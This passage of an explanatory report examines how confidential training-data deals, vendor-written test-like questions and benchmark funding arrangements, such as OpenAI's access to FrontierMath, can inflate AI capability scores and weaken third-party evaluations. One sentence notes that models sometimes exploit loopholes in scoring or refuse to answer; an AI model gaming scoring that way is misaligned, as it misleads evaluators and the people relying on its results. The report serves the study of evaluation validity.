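# Undisclosed training data deals and the validity of third-party capability evaluations

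## Why a test score depends on the training data

AI developers train their models on very large collections of text, code and other material. A third-party evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests what a model can do. Suppose an evaluator gives a new model 100 graduate-level chemistry questions, and the model answers 92 correctly. The evaluator would like to conclude that the model is good at graduate chemistry and would do about as well on new questions. That conclusion may be wrong, because the developer may have trained the model on the same questions or very similar ones, and the evaluator usually has no way of knowing.

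*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares the problem to an exam in which two students score 92%, one by reasoning through every question and the other after seeing the answer key. An examiner who has only the marks cannot tell them apart. Outside evaluators of AI models have an even harder task because they can rarely inspect the training data. Some of that data comes from training data deals, contracts under which a developer licenses, buys or commissions material to train a model. Some of this material is test-like, meaning it resembles a known test in content, format or difficulty.

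The chemistry test is a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. For such tests, evaluators often use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Benchmarking is older than modern AI. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes how computer buyers once ran a benchmark program on several machines to decide which to buy.

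Many people rely on the results without seeing the test questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, expects governments and businesses to need outside evaluators when they decide how to adopt AI (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, describes how its member firms also use third-party assessments to confirm safety claims when making their own risk decisions.

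### Who chooses the training data

For a long time, nobody had to ask what a model had trained on, because whoever designed the test also chose the training data. In the late 1980s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, adopted what researchers call the common task framework to find out whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. Every competitor built a model from the same public training data, and a referee then scored the models on data the competitors had not seen.

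*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components of a benchmark in this tradition: a defined problem, a dataset with a standard division into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Current methods correctly identify the digit in about 99.87% of the test images. This result is easy to interpret because the training images and the test images come as separate sets.

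The split between training and test data relied on trust. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes it as a promise that the learning algorithm will use only the training part. Competitors could do whatever they liked with that part. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarizes the rule as "Anything goes on the training set."

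Developers can still use any training method they like, but they no longer share a common training set. Each language model developer assembles its own training data, much of it from the web, and often keeps it private. Someone else writes the test and often publishes it. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the present confusion to this division of control. An evaluator can have access to the whole test but be unable to compare any of its questions with the training data.

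Most developers do not supply the missing information, so most evaluators work without it. Zhang and colleagues looked at the flagship models of 30 developers, using results that appeared before September 2024, and found enough information for nine. Four of those had open training data and five had published an analysis. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined 41 model releases and gave none of them credit on the same subject. The counts differ partly because the later study required figures for every capability evaluation that a developer reported. It therefore gave no credit to Llama 3.1, which Zhang and colleagues had accepted, even though Meta had published a method and results for key benchmarks.

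### What the evaluator may conclude

Validity is how well the evidence supports the conclusion drawn from a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka follow educational testing in treating it as a property of the conclusion rather than of the test, so the same score can support one claim well and another badly. The evaluator can conclude from 92 correct answers that the model, with those settings, answered 92 of these 100 questions correctly. A claim about other chemistry questions needs more evidence.

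Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for that step. The test questions must be independent of the model, which among other things rules out training on them. They must also be a random sample of the kind of question the claim is about, and there must be enough of them that the result is not down to chance. An evaluator can influence the sample and its size when building or choosing the test, but cannot control independence, because it depends on what the developer did. The conclusion still holds under certain kinds of dependence, but the margin of error is wider and more questions are needed. An evaluator who knows nothing about the training data cannot tell how wide to make the margin.

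Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. Model A's training data contains nothing that resembles them, and the model answers 80 correctly. It would also get about 80 right on 100 new questions of the same kind. Model B is weaker and would get about 60 of those new questions right. However, B's developer bought a question set and trained B on it, and 50 of the bought questions are reworded versions of benchmark questions. B answers all 50 of the matching benchmark questions correctly. It answers 30 of the other 50 correctly, which is its usual rate, so it scores 80 in total, the same as A.

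An evaluator with a copy of the bought set could correct the result by removing the 50 matching questions. B's score on the rest would be 30 out of 50, or 60%, which is about right. Without that copy, the evaluator does not know which questions to remove, or that any need to be removed.

The repair can also fail. The two halves of the benchmark have the same authors, format and habits of phrasing, so practice on one half may help with the other. Suppose that B now answers 35 of the 50 unmatched questions correctly. Its total rises to 85 and it overtakes A. Even the half that nobody copied now gives 70%, while on chemistry questions from different authors B still answers 60%. (People disagree about how much of such a gain to count as real ability.)

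Two terms describe what happened to model B. Train–test overlap is the extent to which test material, exact or altered, appears in the training data. Contamination is overlap that makes a score a poor guide to performance on unseen tasks. Zhang and colleagues prefer the term "overlap" because overlap is not always harmful. In The Pile, a public training collection, they found the phrase "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list", a stock opening from the US law school admission test. The match suggests that the collection contains questions of that type, but the phrase alone does not reveal any answers. Angulo and colleagues similarly treat earlier access to test material as contamination when it lets a model reach the score by some route other than the ability that the score is supposed to measure. Inexact copies can also have this effect, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook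 for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) includes "close variants" of test tasks in its definition of contamination.

OpenAI first reported a leading result for GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and said that there was no contamination. Zhang and colleagues recount that a later check found GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Ten problems is a small sample, and the newer ones could have been harder. Still, a drop from all to none is difficult to explain unless the older problems, or discussions of them, were in the training data.

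Overlap is one of several things that can distort a score. Models sometimes exploit loopholes in the scoring or refuse to answer, and some test questions are broken. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and performance in real use, and lists contamination as one of several causes. Evaluators can find many of the other faults by reading the model's answers, but a correct answer that came from practice on a near-copy of the question may look like any other correct answer.

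### Before and after the base model

The effect of bought material on a model depends on when it enters training. The *International AI Safety Report* divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This gives the model broad information about the world and produces a base model. In post-training, the developer refines the base model for particular uses. The developer may train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or reward its good attempts at tasks (reinforcement learning). For mathematics and code, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct.

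Post-training takes less computing power than pre-training but a lot of human labour, since people have to write the examples or judge the outputs. According to the report, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. A developer that finds a weak chemistry score at this stage has an obvious reason to get more chemistry questions.

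### What changes when the developer buys the data

Concern about overlap between test questions and training data usually focuses on the web. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways this overlap occurs. A benchmark's designers may post it on a public site such as GitHub, and a developer's software later collects the page along with millions of others. Or the designers may build their questions from public material, such as Wikipedia articles, that the developer has also collected. An evaluator can at least search for the questions online. The search can't show which pages the developer kept, but a question that appears on many sites is more suspect than one that appears on none.

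When a developer buys training data from a vendor, there may be no public copy for outsiders to search. Olmo 3 is a language model whose makers publish their training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched its reinforcement learning data and found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since corrected the error. Nothing suggests that a purchase was involved, and Spiesberger and colleagues say it would be unfair to assume Olmo is unusual. They could find the copies only because the data was open. An outside evaluator could not have searched for the same puzzles in a vendor's private file.

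Most web pages are written for reasons unrelated to AI tests, but after a benchmark comes out, a vendor's experts can write new questions that match its subject, format and difficulty. This weakens the common precaution of testing a model on questions newer than its training data. A question may be too recent for the model to have picked it up from an old web page, but someone could still have written several hundred similar questions later for the final months of training.

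Keeping test items secret only partly protects a test's validity. The US standards agency NIST (2026) has begun a voluntary programme that tests models on data it keeps in a closed environment, so that developers cannot train on those items. But this closes only one of the five routes that Angulo and colleagues identify. A new, secret question can still follow a familiar template, so a developer that knows the general form of the test can buy practice data in that form without obtaining any of the items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, distinguish this from training on the test set. Training on the test task breaks no traditional rule, but it makes models hard to compare when one developer has done much more of it than another.

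Even a small purchase can also affect a score. A few hundred web pages would normally be a negligible share of the billions of examples in pre-training, but bought questions often go into post-training, where the whole dataset is far smaller. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from the output of stronger models.

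Spiesberger and colleagues measured how a small share of test-like material in fine-tuning data affects scores. They split MuSR, a reasoning benchmark of 250 questions, into halves and generated four altered versions of each question in one half. These 500 items replaced 500 of the 10,000 ordinary examples in a fine-tuning set. The researchers trained three small models on this mixture and copies of the same models on the ordinary set, then tested both on the other half of MuSR. The models trained on the mixture scored about 10 to 11 percentage points higher, although no question in that half had a version in the training data. The same effect spoiled the repair in the invented example. For one model, Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the comparison copy got worse during training, falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. The comparison copies of the two Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba,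 did not get worse, and the gaps for those models were similar in size. All three models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the exact figures may not carry over, but a ten-point gap would be enough to reorder many leaderboards.

Finally, the purchase contract may forbid both sides to discuss the deal. An evaluator who asks the developer or the vendor about it may then get no answer, even if neither has anything to hide. Public disclosures supply only part of the missing information. *What Carries Forward?* gave 14 of its 41 releases credit for disclosing licensed data sources, but a licensor's name does not reveal which questions were delivered. European law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The form for this summary, which *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) reviews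 field by field, asks developers to list private datasets from database providers and data intermediaries only if they are already publicly known, and to describe the rest in general terms. A question set known only to the parties to the deal would therefore appear, at most, in the general description.

Even the developer may not know exactly what a model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues point out that training now runs through several stages with different datasets, and that a company's own records may not show clearly what data was used at each stage.

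## Finding out what developers buy

Confidential deals can still leave public traces. Sellers may inform shareholders, advertise products or recruit experts, and each of these can show an evaluator roughly what kind of material developers are buying. A company filing, an announcement by the parties or a court paper can document a purchase. A vendor's catalogue shows only that a product is for sale, and perhaps nobody has bought it. Testimony from a named person in the trade is weaker evidence, and anonymous reports are weaker still because the reader cannot tell what the source stands to gain.

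### Where to look

Company filings are strong evidence because a listed company that misstates its revenue risks legal trouble. Court records can be just as reliable. In June 2025, US judge William Alsup ruled on authors' copyright claims against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. His order recorded that Anthropic had spent "many millions of dollars" on printed books, which it then cut up and scanned.

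Job advertisements show what vendors are making, and so indirectly what their customers want. In *本周AI项目推荐｜智能知识、Copula Lab、UniPat…谁在给中国模型造后训练数据与考场？*, a survey of Chinese data vendors, Huang (2026) looked at the openings on a recruiting platform run by one of them, Human Intelligence (智能知识). Most were for programmers, but some were for lawyers, doctors, tax specialists and journalists. Finance experts had to design a realistic investment research task, collect the company reports and market data for it, choose the valuation method and write the standard for accepting an answer. An evaluator who runs a finance test could infer that someone probably wants similar practice material, but not who the customer is.

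Staffing changes can show that a company has started buying data from outside suppliers. In August 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, made AI data a company-level department that finds, buys and checks data for the whole group. *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu about the people who run such departments, says that over a year and a half ByteDance went from relying on its own data to buying on a large scale at high prices. In another Huxiu article, *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an unnamed vendor says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek now has a dedicated data-buying post, while Kimi, a rival, rarely buys from outside.

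Investments can also connect a vendor with a developer. Meta invested in Scale AI, one of the oldest large vendors, in 2025. UniPat is a Chinese company that makes both benchmarks and training data. In September 2026, when it was less than a year old, it was reportedly raising about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba expected to lead the round. Its founder had worked on post-training and synthetic data at Alibaba the year before.

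Leaks are a less predictable source. Mercor, a US vendor that began as a recruitment firm, lost 4 terabytes of data in a breach. Huxiu reports that a class action followed and that Meta suspended its work with the company. The suspension implies that Meta had been a customer, but it doesn't show what Meta had bought or whether any of it resembled a benchmark. The lawsuit may eventually reveal more, since courts can order companies to produce documents.

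### What the deals deliver

The best-documented deals are for archives. Reddit's prospectus for its 2024 stock market listing disclosed data licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. In May 2024 News Corp announced a licence with OpenAI, and its own newspaper, The Wall Street Journal, valued the deal at more than $250 million over five years. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, announced agreements with Google and OpenAI in the first half of 2024 but gave no price. Among academic publishers, Informa, the owner of Taylor & Francis, told investors that Microsoft would pay an initial fee of more than $10 million, and Wiley reported $23 million from a technology company it did not name. Duffy, who founded a company that sells data to AI developers, writes in *The Market for Making AI Better* (2026) that Reddit, Shutterstock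 and News Corp now earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year from licensing data to AI companies.

An archive is mostly ordinary writing, so it is less likely than purpose-written material to resemble a test. Textbooks are an exception because they contain exercises, often with worked solutions, and benchmark writers use textbooks too.

Questions written by experts are harder to trace. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president of Mercor, told Huxiu that data work once meant sorting spam or marking stop signs in photographs, but that Mercor now hires people with doctorates from MIT and Harvard, and mathematics olympiad medallists, to write solutions and scoring criteria. One expert who helped teach OpenAI's models told The Information, a technology news outlet, that he could think of three or four linguistics tasks a week that o3 could not do, but only one or two that GPT-5 could not do. People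 who write difficult benchmarks also look for questions that current models fail, so they may write questions similar to those of a vendor's experts, even if neither group has seen the other's work.

The expert may also write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must contain. In TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, an interview from October 2026, Yunzhong He, who works on post-training and evaluation research at Scale AI, compares grading with a rubric to a teaching assistant marking history essays with the professor's instructions. The assistant doesn't need to be especially clever because the professor has already written down what to look for, and a weaker model can likewise grade a stronger one during training. Some tasks have 40 or 50 criteria, and a few have more than 100. A bought rubric could help a model on a test that rewards the same things, even if none of the questions match.

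Reinforcement learning environments are simulated workplaces or programs where a model practises tasks that are scored automatically. In the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain reported what 18 people at vendors and developers told them about the trade in these environments. One example is a copy of the Airbnb website where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and software compares its answer with the correct one. Another is a folder of code with a bug that the model must fix so that a set of tests passes. This format is much the same as SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark.

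Developers use the same environment for practice, testing or generating worked examples, and vendors often do not know which. One vendor employee estimated that requests for practice outnumbered requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one.

Palazzolo's *'Reinforcement Learning Gym' Startup, Buoyed by Labs' Appetite For Training Data* describes developers paying start-ups such as Fleet for copies of Salesforce and Excel. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, one of the few accounts to name a buyer, reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of copied websites, often at about $20,000 each, to train and develop ChatGPT Agent. This is a press report, not a documented purchase. A faithful copy of a complex product costs more, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a copy of Slack.

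Vendors also buy the internal records of failed companies. Huxiu reports that one vendor, Humanlaya, looks for bankrupt firms that had about 100 employees at their peak, since their emails, chats and business records show how people worked together. The vendor has to reconstruct the connections between these records in a simulated office before a model can practise there. Such material is unlikely to match an academic test, but it could closely resemble a benchmark of office work.

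### How large the market is

Nobody publishes a total for all these purchases. One difficulty is that data has no standard unit. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) proposes its own hierarchy of units for exchanging it. Published estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

A very high estimate of data spending comes from Sean Cai, who runs private benchmarks and helps companies sell their data. In his conference talk *State of Data*, Cai (2026) put spending at $10–15 billion a year for each leading developer, but did not establish what the figure included. Huang attributes a much lower estimate to the vendor Handshake, which estimated that several leading AI companies spend close to $1 billion a year on "human data". Huang's sentence, which is in Chinese, leaves it unclear whether this amount is per company or in total.

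As a rough check against vendors' revenues, Cai's figure of $10–15 billion looks too high for purchases from vendors alone. He says a developer typically works with 20 to 30 vendors. If all the money went to them, the average vendor would receive between about $330 million and $750 million a year from a single customer. Surge AI, one of the largest vendors, had revenue of about $1.2 billion from all its customers in 2024, according to its founder. The market has grown since then. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the host says her guest's company, apparently Mercor, went from annualized revenue of $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months. Cai's figure may include archive licences, the developer's own data staff or the computing needed to generate synthetic data, or it may be wrong.

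The same check suggests that Handshake's figure is per company. If it were the combined spending of several companies, it would be smaller than Surge's 2024 revenue alone. "Human data" probably excludes archive licences and may exclude some environments.

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The report doesn't show that Anthropic spent the money, but the amount is at least in line with the per-company reading. They compare it with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. Cai's figure for data would be about half to four-fifths of that projected spending.

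Chinese spending is far smaller. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (22 November 2026) puts the country's core budget for advanced training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, a little under $300 million. Investors everywhere seem to expect rapid growth. AfterQuery, a US vendor, was valued at $300 million in April 2026 and reportedly at $3.2 billion in September. DePue's *A Stargate for Data* forecasts that developers will spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030.

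For an evaluator, the price of a small order matters more than any of these totals. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 for a single task in an environment. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment, 500 altered test questions were enough to raise scores by about ten points. At those prices, 500 commissioned tasks would cost between $100,000 and $1 million, which would be too little to show up in any public account of a large developer's spending.

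### Who else has the same data

A vendor can sell a dataset to one developer or to several. Mahapatra told Huxiu that Mercor designs some datasets with a developer for that developer's use only and sells others to several buyers, which spreads the cost of the experts, software and checking. Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost about four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

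Developers differ in how they buy data. Palazzolo reports in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that some developers, including Anthropic, have tried many start-ups. Cai writes in *An AI Bubble is a human data problem* that Anthropic is the developer best known for seeking exclusivity when it finds a new type of environment, and that it otherwise buys raw data.

An evaluator who compares models needs to know whether a data deal was exclusive. Suppose three developers buy the same set of chemistry questions and a fourth does not. The three buyers' models may all score higher than they should on a chemistry benchmark. They may still be ranked correctly against each other, but the fourth model will look worse than it is. If the deal is exclusive, only one model gains. The evaluator cannot tell from a catalogue listing which of these has happened.

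Subcontracting makes it hard for even the buyer to know where the material came from. Huxiu's article of 22 November describes an order from a leading Beijing developer for 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming, at 50 yuan each. The main contractor kept about 40% and passed the work to regional firms at 30 yuan an item. Those firms passed it on, at 12 to 15 yuan, to campus agents and people who run online groups for part-time workers. The students who did the work received 1.5 to 3 yuan, or 3–6% of what the developer had paid. Because buyers usually inspected only 3–5% of a delivery, contractors prepared the first 5% carefully and filled the rest using scripts.

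The account is anonymous and describes the worst part of the trade. But a student on that wage has good reason to copy questions from anywhere, including a public benchmark, and the contractor and developer might not notice. A buyer may even prefer some distance from the source. An unnamed head of data purchasing told the same authors that outside vendors act as intermediaries for work at the edge of copyright and privacy law.

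### Material made to resemble a test

Some products are named after the test they follow. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of very difficult expert questions that Scale AI helped create. Another US vendor, Turing, sells a collection called *HLE++*. The product page advertises 5,000 ready-made science and mathematics prompts at graduate to doctoral level, delivered in 24 to 48 hours.

Turing tested the prompts on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and grouped the prompts by how often models succeeded. Models failed all eight attempts at the prompts in one group. Turing intends these for fine-tuning on supplied answers, which does not require the model to find the answers itself. Models occasionally succeeded at the prompts in another group, which Turing intends for reinforcement learning because it needs some correct attempts to reward. (Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees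 wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.) HLE++ is therefore a training product, although the same page also offers it for benchmarking.

Turing says every HLE++ problem is original and resistant to web searches. If so, a comparison with HLE would find no copied questions. HLE++ would still be test-like material, because its problems resemble HLE's in level, subject matter and the demand for a single definite answer. Turing's page documents that the problems are on offer. Turing also reports there that an unnamed leading developer took more than 5,000 of them and accepted every one, but the vendor is the only source for that sale. The page describes the purpose as benchmarking, so it does not show that the developer trained a model on the problems.

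Other offers are less specific. Park and Ustelbay's *hillclimb* announces a company where olympiad medallists design mathematics environments for leading developers. The company's name is the industry's term for raising a model's score step by step. Prime Intellect runs a public collection of environments, which evaluators can at least inspect, and has offered bounties to people who build new ones. Some of the environments on its list follow prominent benchmarks.

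A vendor can also create the test itself. Cai describes how this works in five steps:

1. The vendor hires experts and uses a chatbot to produce plausible tasks in their field.
2. The experts solve the tasks.
3. The vendor keeps the tasks on which a model's answer differs from the expert's.
4. It presents these tasks as a difficult benchmark.
5. It sells data that should improve a model's score on that benchmark.

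The third step guarantees a low score, whether or not the tasks have much to do with real work. In his essay, Cai adds that if a new model does well, the vendor makes the tasks harder so that there still seems to be a lot of room for improvement. He thinks this works best when the buyers are not experts in the field. Cai knows the trade and writes under his own name, but he sells an alternative to these products and does not identify any particular sale.

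Jinyan Su, a post-training researcher quoted by Huxiu, describes the same incentive, writing that benchmark makers naturally want models to score as low as possible, since otherwise nobody would buy their data. In TMTPost's interview, Yunzhong He says that a company might be "bench-maxxing", or training for the score, if it simply produced large amounts of data similar to a leaderboard, but he doesn't accuse anyone of this. He also points out that data which improves an ability will always have something in common with a test of that ability. The other guest, Yiyou Sun, who helps run a benchmark of professional tasks, argues that if the tasks are worth doing, a model trained to do better on them will be more useful at work.

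Some vendors openly build benchmarks and produce training data. Huang says UniPat builds difficult tasks to find a model's weaknesses, produces data to address them, and then trains models to see whether the data helps. UniPat has published several benchmarks. It has also produced more than 4,700 research-level science tasks with scoring guides, which it used to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Mercor has set up a research department to do the same kind of work. Neither case shows that the vendor sold a developer practice material for the vendor's own benchmark.

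The Chinese press has made that accusation about the trade in general. Huxiu's article of 22 November compares vendors to an olympiad tutoring school that also sets the exam. According to the article, a vendor publishes a leaderboard on which almost every well-known model fails, except for one from a company it works with. Some of these tests are unfair, with ambiguous questions or scoring software that rejects correct answers. The vendor then sells developers who did badly practice packs from the same source as the test. The article's opening summary also lists "washing" questions (洗题), apparently meaning rewording them, among the ways vendors help developers raise their scores. All this is anonymous reporting. An article of 3 November on the same site also mentions rumours of developers buying questions to climb leaderboards, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the 22 November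 article relies on the earlier article's publisher for several facts.

The earlier article, published by Huxiu on 3 November, also says that a developer that buys 100,000 items may alter their form after delivery and end up with 300,000, which is one reason a vendor cannot sell that developer the same material again. The source is anonymous, and the account does not connect the items with any benchmark. If the account is right, a vendor's delivery list would include only a third of the items in the final training set. A purchased question that was already close to a test question could have two more versions that the vendor never saw.

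None of these filings, catalogues, interviews and press reports shows a leading developer buying reworded items from a named benchmark. Turing names the benchmark but says that its questions are original, and it does not name the buyer. Huxiu's line about washed questions identifies neither a buyer nor a benchmark. SemiAnalysis names OpenAI, but as a buyer of copied websites. OpenAI also funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but in that case it paid for the test itself. The lack of a public document is only weak evidence that no such purchase has happened, because the contract would normally be confidential and would not have to mention a benchmark. An order for graduate-level chemistry questions with single answers, on which current models fail, could produce material very similar to reworded benchmark items.

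## Checking who paid for the test and who holds the answers

A developer has no need to buy near-copies of a test if it already has the test itself. An evaluator usually cannot see what the developer bought, but can ask the makers of a benchmark who has had access to it. The main questions are:

- Who paid for the benchmark, and on what conditions?
- Who owns the questions and answers, and so decides who else may see them?
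- Which companies have seen the questions, and which have also seen the answers?
- What stops those companies from training on them: a written contract, a spoken promise or nothing?
- Who wrote the questions, and do the same people write training material for a vendor or a developer?
- When someone runs the test, whose computers receive the questions?

A test's makers can normally answer all of these questions, unless a contract prevents them. One such contract delayed Epoch AI's answers about FrontierMath, its mathematics benchmark.

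### FrontierMath and OpenAI

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems, and a specialist typically needs several hours to solve one, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The problems were new and unpublished, so they should not have been in models' training data. Leading models from OpenAI and Google solved less than 2% of them.

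The announcement did not mention that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the statements and solutions, except for a held-out set (test questions, or their answers, that the developer does not receive). Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for that permission before the November launch but received it only ahead of OpenAI's next big announcement.

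That announcement came on 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath. On the same day, Epoch added a line to its research paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not state there who owned the problems or had the solutions.

In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained on LessWrong, an online forum, that mathematicians had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. Meyer (2025) reports in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologized in reply and said the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said there was "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training".

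In a fuller statement later that month, Epoch acknowledged that its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI in public, but not from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. It had told only some of them.

According to the statement, Epoch was also still finalizing the held-out set, so it had no finished set for checking the o3 score when OpenAI announced it. Besiroglu had described the set as one OpenAI had not seen, but OpenAI would receive its 50 problems without the solutions. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that he believed OpenAI had reported the result accurately, but that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-out problems.

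A spoken promise is hard to enforce, and this one covered only training. A developer can also fit a model to a test without training on it. Suppose engineers build ten versions of a model, run the test on each and keep the one with the highest score. If they do this many times, they will select changes that help with these particular problems, even though the problems never enter the training data. The critic Gary Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI should disclose whether it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the material. OpenAI had not answered the magazine's question about training when Meyer's article appeared. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all. If true, this would rule out selection as well as training, but outsiders could not check it.

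### The o3 score and later checks

On 18 April 2025, Epoch published results from its own test of o3, which OpenAI had just released to the public. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that the model scored about 10%, less than half the score OpenAI had announced.

The drop has more ordinary explanations than contamination. OpenAI tested a pre-release version in December, and the public got a different one. Epoch AI suggests in the benchmark's documentation, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, that OpenAI may have let the model compute for longer, given it better supporting software or used a different selection of problems (180 instead of 290). The longer computing time fits what OpenAI said in December. BusinessGhana quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, as saying that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", and reports that OpenAI's December results also included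 a lower figure, which matched Epoch's. Training on the solutions would probably have helped the public version too, and a model that had memorized most of the answers should have scored far more than 25%.

OpenAI had the means to raise its score unfairly, but the known facts do not show that it did. The low public score is some evidence against large-scale memorization. A small gain from selecting model versions could not be detected from any of these figures.

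The held-out set has since allowed a more direct check on newer models. FrontierMath now has a base set, Tiers 1–3, and a smaller set of even harder problems, Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI also has the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, while only Epoch has the other 20. (These numbers predate a June 2026 revision of the benchmark.) If OpenAI's models had learned the solutions that OpenAI holds, they should do better on those problems than on the rest. The table combines the GPT-5.4 result with an earlier one from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

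| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solution | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems that OpenAI had not received. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same tendency. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* reports that five of the eight problems that model solved were held out. Epoch concluded that the GPT-5.2 Pro result showed no evidence of over-fitting. This seems right, although the 20 held-out problems may be easier, which could hide some benefit from access to the others. Comparing other developers' models on the two parts would help settle that.

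On Tiers 1–3 the gap is in the opposite direction. Epoch found neither GPT-5.4 Pro gap statistically significant. By a rough calculation, chance could easily produce a gap of up to 15 points between groups of 237 and 53 problems, so the comparison could miss a real advantage of five or ten points. OpenAI also has the statements of all 53 held-out problems in this group and could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them, so withholding only the solutions makes cheating more expensive but does not prevent it.

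### What Epoch changed

In June 2025 Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), he said that for later benchmarks Epoch would keep ownership, give AI companies equal access, tell every contributor who was paying, and name the funders at release.

These commitments do not undo the original deal, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current page for the benchmark, still says that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset. But they seem to have shaped Epoch's next project, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Epoch began it with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization. No one had any solutions to leak when the project began. Epoch wrote programs that check proposed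 solutions, and it charges companies for access to these programs on the same non-exclusive terms.

Epoch AI still takes money from developers. Its *Funders* page lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including two OpenAI projects in 2026, one for a FrontierMath data audit and one for the checking programs. An evaluator who ruled out every benchmark maker with such clients might have few left to choose from, so the conditions attached to the payment matter more than the payment itself. When xAI paid Epoch to test Grok 4, Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish the results. It published a score of 2% on Tier 4 (network errors spoiled 8 of the 48 attempts).

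People also move between testing AI and selling training data. Besiroglu and three other employees left Epoch to start Mechanize, a company that creates data for training AI to do office and other work. Nothing suggests that they took any test material. But someone who has spent a year designing hard problems knows what scores well on the test, and a confidentiality agreement can't remove that knowledge.

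### Unequal access to Chatbot Arena

A benchmark that no developer owns can still give some developers better access than others. Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user types a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Thousands of votes produce a rating for each model. Users keep supplying new questions, so a developer cannot buy the answers in advance.

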